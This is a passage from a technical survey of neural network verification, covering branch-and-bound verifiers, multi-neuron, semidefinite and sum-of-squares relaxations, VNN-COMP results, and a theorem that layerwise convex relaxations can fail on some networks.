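| lsnc | Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s | 15.8 µs |
| nn4sys | α,β-CROWN | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 356 µs |
| nn4sys | Relaxed clipping | 2.7 million | 1,194 s | 444 µs |
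| nn4sys | Complete clipping | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 1,329 µs |

On lsnc, which concerns the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping took about 20 times as long per subproblem but needed only 1/27 as many, so it was the fastest method. On nn4sys, which concerns networks used in computer systems such as databases, it halved the number of subproblems but took nearly four times as long on each, so it was slower than no clipping. Relaxed clipping gave a smaller reduction per unit of effort on lsnc but saved time on both benchmarks.

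Joint constraints are more worthwhile when the verifier doesn't have to recompute them for every subproblem. MN-BaB can reuse PRIMA's constraints, GCP-CROWN generates cuts on hardware that branch and bound leaves mostly idle, and BICCOS starts from proofs the search has already produced. Each constraint still adds a multiplier to optimise, so too many weak ones can slow the verifier down.

### Which leading verifiers use joint constraints

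The branch-and-bound verifiers MN-BaB and GCP-CROWN, both from 2022, start from single-neuron bounds but then add constraints that involve several neurons at once. They apply this tighter relaxation to the subproblems as well as to the original problem. Mao and colleagues' 2024 statement that all existing branch-and-bound verifiers use single-neuron relaxations is therefore wrong about these two, though it is true of β-CROWN by itself.

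The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the broadest comparison of current tools. The organisers run every tool on machines of similar cost, with a time limit for each instance. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others are scaled accordingly. The table gives main-track results from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The last column is based on the teams' descriptions of their tools.

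| Tool | 2025 score, out of 1,600 | 2026 score, out of 2,400 | Constraints on several neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | Cuts from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS |
| Vibecheck | Did not enter | 2,278.6 | None listed |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | None listed |

α,β-CROWN won in both years, and in July 2026 it solved 94% of the instances in the main track. It has also included Clip-and-Verify since 2025. Its developers reported that clipping reduced the running time by more than 50% on neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controller is stable. The lsnc figures above show a saving of 27%.

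Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, optimised slopes, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and a GPU branch-and-bound solver. The mixed-integer solver may generate cuts internally, but the description mentions no joint constraints in the tool's own bounds. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that also rules out combinations of neuron states. In 2026 it lost many points for wrong or unsupported answers, so its score understates how many instances it could solve.

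These results do not show how much the cuts contributed to α,β-CROWN's lead, because the tools differ in many other ways. The value of branching is easier to see. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple used α-CROWN without splitting and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of this difference comes from benchmarks whose designers had removed the instances that CROWN could prove. On a malware-classification benchmark without this filtering, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

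Even networks with certified training can be hard for complete verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six such networks, using 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for one wide CIFAR-10 network. The competition used 60 of these instances, including 18 chosen from those that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33.

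### Whole-layer relaxations in branch and bound

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the bounding method in β-CROWN's search with a tighter one. They mainly consider perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Their earlier method, SDP-CROWN, intersects the box of pre-activation intervals with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. The new method also keeps the affine image of the previous layer's ellipsoid, which is the set of all Wx + b with x in that ellipsoid.

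The affine image preserves relations between neurons. For ρ(x) − ρ(x) on [−1, 1], the box contains every pair of pre-activations in a square, but the affine image is only the line segment where the two are equal. The method then searches for a single linear bound on a weighted sum of all the layer's outputs that holds at every point in the intersection of the three sets. This makes it a multi-neuron relaxation of the whole layer. An exact treatment would require a large semidefinite constraint, so Chiu and colleagues use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The bounds remain sound but lose some precision.

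During branch and bound, the verifier keeps the multipliers for the affine image at the values it found before the first split, so it can compute the slowest part of the bound once and reuse it in every subproblem. The table shows the percentage of images verified on the five networks whose training did not limit how fast the output can change. Methods with branch and bound had 150 seconds per image. PGD attacks give an upper limit on the percentage that can be verified.

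| Network | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with splitting | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 29.5 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 24 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 12.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

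BICCOS's cuts raised the share of images β-CROWN verified by only one percentage point on each network. Even without splitting, the affine-image relaxation verified far more images than either of them and averaged 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with 104 to 147 seconds for the other two. Splitting added another 4.5 to 17.5 points. For this kind of perturbation, the tighter relaxation was worth the extra time per bound.

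The comparison omits MN-BaB and Clip-and-Verify. Chiu and colleagues left out GCP-CROWN because its procedure cannot generate proper cuts for Euclidean perturbations. The results do not directly apply to perturbations that limit each pixel separately, where the input set is itself a box and α,β-CROWN's usual bounds lose much less.

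## Semidefinite and sum-of-squares relaxations

The affine-image method belongs to a family of relaxations that start from quadratic constraints instead of linear ones. A ReLU with pre-activation v and output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z(z − v) = 0.

The equation allows only z = 0 or z = v, and the inequalities require z to be the larger of the two. An input interval l ≤ x ≤ u is equivalent to the quadratic constraint x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

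### Replacing products by a matrix

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) puts the number 1, the inputs and all the neurons' outputs into one vector w and forms the matrix P = wwᵀ. The entries of P include the variables and all products of two variables, so every constraint above is linear in these entries. The only non-convex condition left is that P has rank one. The relaxation drops this condition but still requires P to be positive semidefinite. The result is a semidefinite program, which a solver can optimise in polynomial time.

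P is positive semidefinite when, for every linear combination q of the variables, the value P assigns to q² is at least the square of the value it assigns to q. This condition is equivalent to infinitely many linear inequalities and applies to all the neurons jointly.

One of these inequalities shows how the relaxation bounds a ReLU. If z(z − v) = 0, then (2z − v)² = v². Let V be the value P assigns to v². Then (2z − v)² ≤ V, so

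z ≤ (v + √V)/2.

For a neuron whose only input is v, the semidefinite relaxation is never tighter than the triangle relaxation. When v is in [−1, 1], V is at most 1, which gives the triangle's upper line. When v is in [−1, 3], the semidefinite bound is looser. At v = 0 it allows z up to 0.87, while the triangle allows 0.75.

The semidefinite relaxation gains precision when a neuron has several inputs. If v = x − y, then V depends on the entry for the product xy, and other neurons with the same inputs use the same entry. Salman and colleagues' single-neuron limit does not apply here because it covers only verifiers that relax each neuron using its own pre-activation alone.

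In the running example, y + ρ(x − y) on the unit square, the triangle relaxation has its false maximum at x = y = 1. There the semidefinite relaxation's input constraints force the entries for x², y² and xy to equal 1, so V = 0 and the neuron must output 0. The semidefinite bound is not exact, however, because at x = y ≈ 0.85 the relaxation allows a network output of (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.21. The next table compares upper bounds on three small networks. In its fourth column, the linear constraints are the hull over one neuron's inputs for the network that computes the maximum, and k-ReLU for the other two.

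| Network and input set | Triangle | Semidefinite | Linear constraints on several variables | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y + ρ(x − y) on [0, 1]² | 1.5 | 1.21 | 1 | 1 |
| ρ(x + y) + ρ(x − y) on [−1, 1]² | 3 | 2.41 | 2 | 2 |
| ρ(x) − ρ(x) on [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Well-chosen linear constraints do best on all three, but a verifier has to find them, and a large layer has too many candidates to list. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the triangle relaxation can also grow with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer of m neurons with d inputs in [−1, 1], random weights of ±1 and the sum of the neurons as output. The triangle bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

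### Early results and their cost

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.1. The table shows the share of images each method failed to certify and the share on which a PGD attack succeeded. The gradient bound is an earlier method that works only for networks with one hidden layer.

| Training | PGD attack | Semidefinite | Linear program | Gradient bound |
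|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| On a linear relaxation | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Adversarial | 9% | 18% | 100% | – |

The semidefinite relaxation gave useful bounds on all three networks, none of which was trained for it. On the adversarially trained network, which has three hidden layers, the linear and semidefinite programs both took their intermediate intervals from IBP, so the full triangle relaxation would have given an error bound below 100%. The intervals also mattered for the semidefinite program, which left more than 90% of images uncertified without the quadratic constraints they provide for hidden neurons.

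The semidefinite relaxation took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear program. Its matrix has a row for every neuron, so the number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, and each step of a standard interior-point solver takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows. Chiu and colleagues write that even the best semidefinite solvers remain impractical above 10,000 neurons.

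### Exact for one layer, loose for several

In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied when the semidefinite relaxation is exact for a modified attack problem, which is to find the input closest to x̂ for which the last hidden layer's output lies within a distance r of a target ẑ. For a single neuron with ẑ = 1 and x̂ = −1, the relaxation is exact unless ½ ≤ r < 1. For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proved that it is exact if r is small enough relative to the target's smallest entry and x̂ is not too far from the target.

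The proof uses the fact that every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between vectors. The relaxation in effect replaces each number in the network with a vector, and it is exact when all these vectors lie along one axis. With one hidden layer, the target constraint keeps the output vectors in a ball, and the point of the ball closest to the origin is on the axis. A second layer turns the ball into a region bounded by a hyperboloid. Points off the axis can then be almost as close to the origin, so the solver can often get a lower value by using vectors off the axis.

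In Zhang's experiments on a convolutional MNIST network, the relaxation was exact in every case with one layer and in none with two or more. Each case took 15 to 60 minutes. The relaxation is often loose for the usual robustness problem, where any wrong label counts as a failure, which corresponds to letting r go to infinity. The one-layer theorem therefore does not make ordinary robustness certificates exact.

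### Non-negative products

The basic relaxation leaves ρ(x) − ρ(x) at the triangle's bound because no constraint directly links the two outputs, c and d. Multiplying non-negative quantities gives constraints that do. Since c, d, c − x and d − x are all non-negative, so are c(d − x) and d(c − x). Because c² = cx and d² = dx, these two products sum to −(c − d)², which is non-negative only if c = d. The matrix entries satisfy the same relations, so the computed range shrinks to 0.

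Zhang and colleagues include all such products in their doubly non-negative relaxation, *(DNN)^2*. If they also required P to factor as BBᵀ with no negative entries in B, the relaxation would be exact for every ReLU network, but even checking this condition is NP-hard. Their relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite with no negative entries, and it was exact in all but two of their test instances. The test networks were very small, with random weights and two inputs, so it remains unknown how often the relaxation is exact on large trained networks.

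To save memory, Zhang and colleagues replace P with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The new problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum that is not a valid bound, and a separate check must confirm the result. The solver reached the relaxation's true optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. The direct method ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. But the check is a semidefinite program of the original size, so the full procedure does not yet scale.

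DeepSDP, another semidefinite verifier, can link neurons with a different inequality, (c − d)(c − d − (a − b)) ≤ 0, where c and d are the outputs of two neurons with pre-activations a and b. This also gives c = d when a = b. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which DeepSDP is exact without these inequalities. The conditions cover a single neuron, one layer with an ellipsoidal input set, and one layer with a box input set where each neuron has its own input.

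### SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues' SDP-CROWN derives a formula from a semidefinite relaxation and applies it inside ordinary backward substitution. It is designed for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, where CROWN loses precision by enclosing the ball of allowed inputs in a box.

Take ρ(x) + ρ(y) on the unit disc. CROWN's upper lines add up to (x + y)/2 + 1. The inequality from the start of this discussion gives

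ρ(x) + ρ(y) ≤ (x + y)/2 + (√X + √Y)/2,

where X and Y are the matrix entries for x² and y². The box allows both to be 1, but on the disc X + Y ≤ 1, so the last term is at most √2/2 ≈ 0.71. Over the disc, the upper bound falls from 1.71 to 1.41, which is the true maximum. With n coordinates, the constant term falls from n/2 to √n/2, a factor of √n. Chiu and colleagues prove that this is the largest possible improvement in the constant for a single ReLU layer on a ball centred at zero.

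For a ball with centre x̂ and radius r, output weights c and any slopes g, their general bound is

c·ρ(x) ≥ g·x − ½(λ(r² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ), where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

The bound holds for every λ > 0, so the verifier can keep CROWN's slopes, replace only the constant, and improve λ and the slopes together by gradient steps. This adds one number per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation adds about n² numbers for a layer of n neurons.

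The table shows the percentage of 200 images verified on each network. The radius is 1 for the first network, 0.3 for the other two MNIST networks, 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge and 24/255 for the rest. "Best with splitting" is the highest result among β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. The Lipschitz bound is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a change in its input.

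| Network | α-CROWN | Best with splitting | Lipschitz bound | SDP-CROWN | Seconds per image, SDP-CROWN | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.5 | 41 | 29 | 32.5 | 2.5 | 54 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0 | 19.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 12 | 84.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | 88 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 7.5 | 20 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 0 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 | 16 | 59.5 |
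| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24.5 | 36 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 10 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 6 | 18 | 33 | 43.5 | 9 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 22.5 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 46 | 25 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 2.5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 73 | 72.5 |

SDP-CROWN verified the most images on every network except the smallest. On that network, GCP-CROWN's cuts did better but took 173 seconds per image. The full semidefinite relaxation was tighter still there, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the larger networks. The largest network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights.

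Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine networks to limit how fast their outputs can change, which is why the simple Lipschitz bound does so well. SDP-CROWN improves on that bound by 2.5 to 16.5 percentage points. It falls much further short of the PGD limit in the affine-image experiments, whose networks were not trained this way.

### Sum-of-squares proofs

A sum-of-squares relaxation bounds the output by searching for an algebraic proof. To show that the output is at most γ, it writes γ minus the output as a sum of squares, plus input and ReLU inequalities multiplied by sums of squares, plus multiples of the equations. In a proof of order ω, no term has degree above 2ω. For example, the triangle's upper line on [−1, 1] follows from

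(v + 1)/2 − z = ¼(1 + v − 2z)² + ¼(1 − v²),

which holds whenever z² = zv. The last term follows from the interval constraints, because 1 − v² = ½(1 − v)²(1 + v) + ½(1 + v)²(1 − v). These terms have degree 3, so the proof has order 2.

Higher orders give tighter bounds but much larger semidefinite programs, so it is useful to know when a low order is enough. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, study one-layer networks on a box. Their theorem says that order 2 gives the exact maximum under these conditions:

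- Each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other unstable neuron.
- In each pair, the shared inputs enter both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a factor.
- Whatever values the shared inputs take, each neuron's private inputs can still make its pre-activation negative or positive.
- The objective depends on a pair's inputs only through the shared sum and each neuron's private weighted sum.

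The relaxation is "block-sparse" because it builds a separate proof for each pair of neurons and each unpaired neuron, then adds the proofs together, instead of using one large program for the whole layer.

The paper's example has four inputs between −1 and 1 and the output

ρ(½u₁ + u₂) + 2ρ(−½u₁ + u₃) − ρ(u₄) + ρ(u₂ + 2).

The last neuron is always on. The first two share u₁ and form a pair, and the third has its own input. For any u₁, the private inputs u₂ and u₃ can make each paired neuron's pre-activation positive or negative, since |½u₁| ≤ ½. The true maximum is 6.5, at u = (−1, 1, 1, −1). The triangle relaxation gives 7 because it allows the first neuron to output 1 at this point instead of ½. Azuma and colleagues solved the order-2 program for the pair numerically and obtained the exact value to within solver precision.

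The proof relies on the two neurons of a pair interacting only through their shared sum. When that sum is at either end of its range, the private inputs vary independently, so the joint hull is a product of two triangles. The hull of the whole pair is the convex hull of these two products. Azuma and colleagues show that this hull equals the set obtained by taking each neuron's hull separately and requiring both to have the same value of the shared sum. Any linear bound on the pair is therefore a sum of bounds on single neurons, and each single-neuron bound has an order-2 proof.

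A linear program can therefore also solve the same pairs exactly. The hull over each neuron's separate inputs, from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, gives 6.5 in the example. So we learn more from the result about sum-of-squares proofs than about which networks need them. Azuma and colleagues leave open what happens when a neuron shares inputs with two or more others, or when a pair has two independent shared sums.

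For unpaired neurons, the theorem also needs a condition on the objective that the printed version omits. The network y + ρ(x − y) on the unit square meets all the stated conditions, since it has only one unstable neuron, but no sum-of-squares proof of any order shows that its output is at most 1. If such a proof existed, it would include a term τ(1 − x) with multiplier τ. Where x > y, the terms of the proof must add up to 1 − x. This sum is zero on the edge x = 1, so all the other terms vanish there, and they vanish to second order because their multipliers are never negative. The whole slope must therefore come from τ(1 − x), so τ = 1 along this edge. On the edge y = 1, the terms must again add up to zero, but 1 − x is positive for x < 1, so τ = 0. This is a contradiction, because the two edges meet at (1, 1).

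At any fixed order, the computed bound therefore stays above 1, but it approaches 1 as the order rises. The gap in the proof comes from a one-neuron result in the 2025 paper, where the objective contains only the neuron's output, with no separate input such as y.

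## Why every multi-neuron relaxation fails on some network

kPoly and PRIMA relax small groups of neurons because the joint hull of a whole layer takes too much computation. A verifier with unlimited time could use every valid constraint on a layer at once, and one might expect its bounds to be exact. Mao and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, prove that on some networks they are not. The same holds for constraints that span any fixed share of the network's layers short of all of them.

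### The tightest relaxation of one layer or several

The relaxation P₁ works through a network one layer at a time, and each affine map and each ReLU step counts as a separate layer. For an input polytope X, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start with S₀ = X.
2. For layer j, form all pairs of a value in Sⱼ₋₁ and the layer's output for that value, and take the convex hull of these pairs.
3. Let Sⱼ be the set of outputs that occur in the hull, and go on to the next layer.

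The output bounds are the smallest and largest values in the last set. No other sound layerwise relaxation is tighter than P₁, even one with nonlinear constraints. Mao and colleagues classify k-ReLU and PRIMA as looser versions of P₁.

Pᵣ does the same for windows of r consecutive layers. The vector v⁽ⁱ⁾ contains the values after layer i, and v⁽⁰⁾ is the input. For each i, Pᵣ takes the values of v⁽ⁱ⁾ that the earlier constraints allow, runs them through the next r layers, and forms the convex hull of the resulting sequences (v⁽ⁱ⁾, …, v⁽ⁱ⁺ʳ⁾). The windows overlap, and a point must satisfy the constraints from all of them.

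For a network with L layers, P_L has a single window that covers all of them. This relaxation is the convex hull of the network's whole graph, which gives exact bounds but is impractical to compute. GCP-CROWN's cuts can link neurons in any layers, so Mao and colleagues classify it as a looser version of P_L.

### Later layers cannot correct an earlier hull

The layerwise result rests on a lemma about splitting a network into an earlier part f₁ and a later part f₂. Let ℓ and u be the lower and upper bounds that P₁ computes for the whole network, and let conv stand for the convex hull. Then

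ℓ ≤ min f₂(conv f₁(X)) and u ≥ max f₂(conv f₁(X)).

P₁'s bounds can be no tighter than the exact bounds of f₂ on the convex hull of f₁'s outputs over X. The set that P₁ computes after f₁ is convex and contains all of these outputs, so it contains their hull. P₁ builds its constraints on the later layers from this set, so they must allow every point in it. The relaxation therefore allows the output f₂(p) for any point p in the hull, even if no input in X leads to p.

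Replacing f₁(X) with its convex hull changes nothing if f₁(X) is already convex. Otherwise, the hull contains points that the network never reaches, and the bounds are loose whenever f₂ takes a value at one of those points that is above its maximum or below its minimum on f₁(X).

### A bent path

Mao and colleagues construct such a network with one input x in [−1, 1]. Its first ReLU layer computes

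u = (ρ(x + 1), ρ(x)).

As x rises from −1 to 0, the second neuron stays off and u moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0). As x rises from 0 to 1, both neurons increase and u moves on to (2, 1). The possible values of u therefore form a path with a bend at (1, 0). The remaining layers compute

f = 2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − ½|,

where T is any positive number. This takes four more ReLUs, since |v| = ρ(v) + ρ(−v).

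Up to the bend, u₂ is 0, so the second term equals T and f is at least T. After the bend, u₁ − 1 and u₂ both equal x, so f = 2T(x + |x − ½|). This equals T for x up to ½ and is larger for x above ½. The true minimum is therefore T.

The convex hull of the path also contains (1, ½), the midpoint of its two ends. Both terms of f are 0 there, so P₁ returns a lower bound of 0. The error is T, which can be arbitrarily large.

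The construction works for any input polytope with more than one point, because an affine layer can first map the polytope onto [−1, 1]. Negating the output gives a network whose upper bound is wrong by T.

The fault lies in the network and not in the function it computes. As a function of x, f falls from 3T to T, stays level until x = ½ and rises to 3T again. It is convex, and the network

T + 2Tρ(−x) + 4Tρ(x − ½)

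computes it with one hidden layer. Even the triangle relaxation is exact on this version. On the deeper version, the triangle relaxation and P₁ both return [0, 3T], so joint constraints gain nothing there.

### Errors relative to the true range

The error can be arbitrarily large here only because T scales the output. For any T, the computed range [0, 3T] is 1.5 times as wide as the true range [T, 3T]. Mao and colleagues therefore prove separately that the ratio of the two widths can also be arbitrarily large.

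The construction uses the first layer u = (ρ(x), ρ(1 − x)). As x goes from −1 to 1, u moves in a straight line from (0, 2) to (0, 1), then in another to (1, 0). The product u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1) is 0 everywhere on this path but ¼ at (½, 1), a point in the path's convex hull. A ReLU network can approximate 8T times this product to within ½. The true output range is then at most 1 wide, while the range from P₁ is at least 2T − 1 wide.

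A smaller network with the same first layer makes the point without any approximation:

ρ(x) − ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)).

On [−1, 1], 1 − x is never negative, so the innermost ReLU leaves it unchanged. The network therefore computes ρ(x) − ρ(x) again, which is always 0, but it computes the second ρ(x) one layer later. At the point (½, 1) in the hull, however, the first copy is ½ and the second is ρ(1 − 1) = 0, so the output is ½. P₁ returns [0, ½], although the true range is {0}.

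| Network | Triangle | P₁ | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| y + ρ(x − y) on the unit square | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ρ(x) − ρ(x), both copies in one layer | [−½, ½] | 0 | 0 |
| ρ(x) − ρ(x), second copy one layer later | [−½, ½] | [0, ½] | 0 |
| Bent path with f | [0, 3T] | [0, 3T] | [T, 3T] |

P₁ is exact when both copies are in the same layer because one constraint can then require them to be equal. When the copies are in different layers, the first hull has already lost the exact relation between the first copy and x before the network computes the second copy.

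### Constraints that span several layers

P₃ gives exact bounds on both networks where P₁ does not. One of its windows runs from the first pre-activations to the outputs of the second ReLU layer. The final output is a linear function of that layer's outputs, so its minimum and maximum over the convex hull are the true ones.

P₃ also fails on some longer networks. Mao and colleagues prove that, for every fraction α below 1 and every T, there is a network on which Pᵣ misses the true minimum by at least T, where L is the number of layers and r is αL rounded down (and at least 1). So even a relaxation whose windows each cover 99% of the layers fails on some network.

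The proof adds at least r identity layers, which copy u unchanged, to the bent-path network between the bent path and the layers that compute f. Every window that begins before the path is complete then ends before the computation of f begins, so it can relate x to copies of u but contains no information about f. Windows that begin later start from the convex hull of the path, which includes (1, ½). The identity layers pass this false value to the last layers, which turn it into an output of 0.

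The original network has two layers up to the path and three after it. The formula in the proof gives these lengths for the extended network:

| Fraction α | Total layers | Layers per window | Inserted layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 594 | 595 |

Inserting identity layers also extends the result about relative error to Pᵣ.

### Sigmoid, tanh and other activations

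The layerwise theorem also holds for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, because the classical universal approximation theorem covers them all. The proof first approximates a bent path closely enough that its image is still not convex. It then picks a point that is in the convex hull of this image but not in the image itself, and adds layers that approximate a large multiple of the distance to that point. The output of these layers is close to 0 at the chosen point and large everywhere on the image.

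Relaxations that span several layers need a different proof, because a layer of tanh neurons does not copy its input exactly. In place of identity layers, Mao and colleagues use layers that keep a false point halfway between two real ones. With tanh, the steps are:

1. Choose two real values whose midpoint is not a real value. Apply an affine map that sends them to −1 and 1 in every coordinate, which puts their midpoint at 0.
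2. Apply tanh. The two real values move to about −0.76 and 0.76, and the midpoint stays at 0.
3. Multiply by about 1.31, which returns the real values to −1 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as needed.

At every layer, the false point is the average of the values from two real runs of the network, so no window within these layers can exclude it. Both tanh and the affine maps are one-to-one, so the false point stays distinct from every value a real input can produce. The last layers approximate a multiple of the squared distance to the false point.

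The argument requires a one-to-one activation with two inputs at which the average of the outputs equals the output at the average input. Sigmoid, tanh, arctangent and softsign all meet these conditions.

### Merging the inserted layers first

In the ReLU version, a verifier could easily remove the identity layers before relaxing anything. The values in u are never negative, so any ReLUs in the inserted layers are stable, and verifiers already treat stable neurons as affine. Merging these layers leaves only the original five, on which P₃ is exact. The 60-layer network is therefore a poor example of a network that would defeat a well-built verifier.

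The objection does not affect the theorem about P₁, whose networks contain no inserted layers. It also fails for tanh, where the inserted layers are nonlinear, so a verifier cannot combine them by multiplying matrices.

The layers inserted into a ReLU network can also perform nontrivial computation. Suppose the first layers compute x and D = 1 − |x|, and each inserted step keeps x and replaces D with z(D). The function z rises from 0 at D = 0 to ½ at D = 1/6, falls to 0 at D = 1/3 and rises to ½ at D = ½. Above ½ it leaves D unchanged. Each step triples the number of pieces on [0, ½], so after k steps D is a function of x with more than 3^k linear pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 3^k neurons to compute it.

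At x = −1 and x = 1, D starts at 0 and stays there. Averaging these two runs gives x = 0 and D = 0 at every inserted layer. Since z(0) = 0, the inserted layers would compute the same values if they started from this average, so the windows of Pᵣ cannot exclude it, for the same reason as before. But the true value of D at x = 0 is 1. If the last layers compute 2T(|x| + D), the true output is at least T, because D is at least ½ whenever |x| is at most ½, but the relaxation still allows an output of 0. With enough inserted steps, the relaxation fails even if its windows cover a fixed fraction of the layers, for any fraction below 1, and the network has no redundant layers to remove.

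The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee that windows covering a given share of the layers give exact bounds on every network, unless that share is all of them. Mao and colleagues call this limit a "universal convex barrier". The name is a little too broad, since P_L is a convex relaxation and its bounds are exact. The theorem also doesn't cover Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite relaxation, because its matrix contains products of neurons from all layers, though that relaxation has other inaccuracies. Branch and bound can avoid the limit by dividing the input set until the bounds are exact.

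The results also concern networks designed to make the relaxations fail. They do not show how large the error of P₁ would be on a network trained for image classification, and that error is hard to measure because the hull of a whole layer is too large to compute. Bent paths are common, however. One appears whenever an unstable neuron shares a layer with a neuron that still varies with the same input after the unstable one switches off. Whether a bent path affects the bounds depends on what the later layers compute.

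### How the claim was reversed

The same three researchers argued the opposite in the first version of this work, a preprint posted in October 2024. They stated that joint relaxation gives exact bounds on every ReLU network if the verifier can relax enough neurons of a layer together. One of their theorems was that relaxing k neurons jointly is enough for any network with at most k unstable neurons per layer. They concluded that branch and bound was no longer necessary for finding exact bounds, although no algorithm for computing the required hulls existed yet.

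The argument depended on a false lemma that a ReLU network always maps a convex polytope to a convex polytope. If the lemma were true, the hulls in P₁ would never add false points. It holds for affine layers. For ReLU layers, the preprint described the image of a polytope as the part of it with no negative coordinates, but a ReLU sets negative coordinates to 0 rather than discarding the points that have them.

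Before the ReLU, the pairs (x + 1, x) form a straight segment from (0, −1) to (2, 1). After the ReLU, they form a bent path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 1), which is not convex. The preprint mistakenly describes only the part from (1, 0) to (2, 1). This description is unsound because it omits the part from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which the network produces for negative x.

The problem does not appear in the preprint's worked example, y + ρ(x − y) on the unit square, with pre-activations a = x − y and b = y. For each b, a ranges from −b to 1 − b. This interval always contains 0, so raising a negative a to 0 gives a point already in the set. The image is convex, and both the preprint's description of it and the resulting bounds of [0, 1] are correct.

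The network with the delayed copy of ρ(x) contradicts the preprint's theorem in the simplest possible case. Each of its ReLU layers has two neurons, only one of them unstable, so by the theorem, relaxing one neuron at a time over all of its layer's pre-activations should give the exact maximum. But even P₁, which relaxes the whole layer together, overestimates the maximum by ½.

The original argument still shows that P₁ is exact on X if every layer's set of actual outputs is a convex polytope, as it is for the maximum. The published paper uses this condition to prove that a verifier can recover exact bounds by dividing the input set.

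Mao and colleagues have since formalised their proofs in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Lean would have rejected the preprint's lemma, because the claim about ReLU layers has no valid proof. Readers still need to check that the formal definitions of a network, P₁ and Pᵣ match those in the paper.

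## Recovering exact bounds by rewriting the network or splitting the input

P₁ does not give exact bounds for some networks, but Mao and colleagues give two ways to make its bounds exact. The first replaces the network with another that computes the same function on the input set. The second splits the input set into parts on which P₁ is exact.

### Clipping the output at its true extremes

Let t be the output of a network f, and let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of t on the input polytope X. The current version of the paper by Mao and colleagues adds one more ReLU layer, so that the new network outputs

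g = m + ρ(t − m) − ρ(t − n).

For t between m and n, the first ReLU returns t − m and the second returns 0, so g = t. Inputs from X produce no other values of t, so f and g agree on X. The new layer changes only the extra values that the relaxation allows, raising any t below m to m and lowering any t above n to n.

P₁ takes the joint hull of the two new neurons over whatever interval it has computed for t. Since g is linear in their outputs, its extremes over the hull occur at points where both neurons receive the same value of t. At these points, g lies between m and n. On the bent-path network from the previous section, the clip tightens the computed range from [0, 3T] to the true range, [T, 3T].

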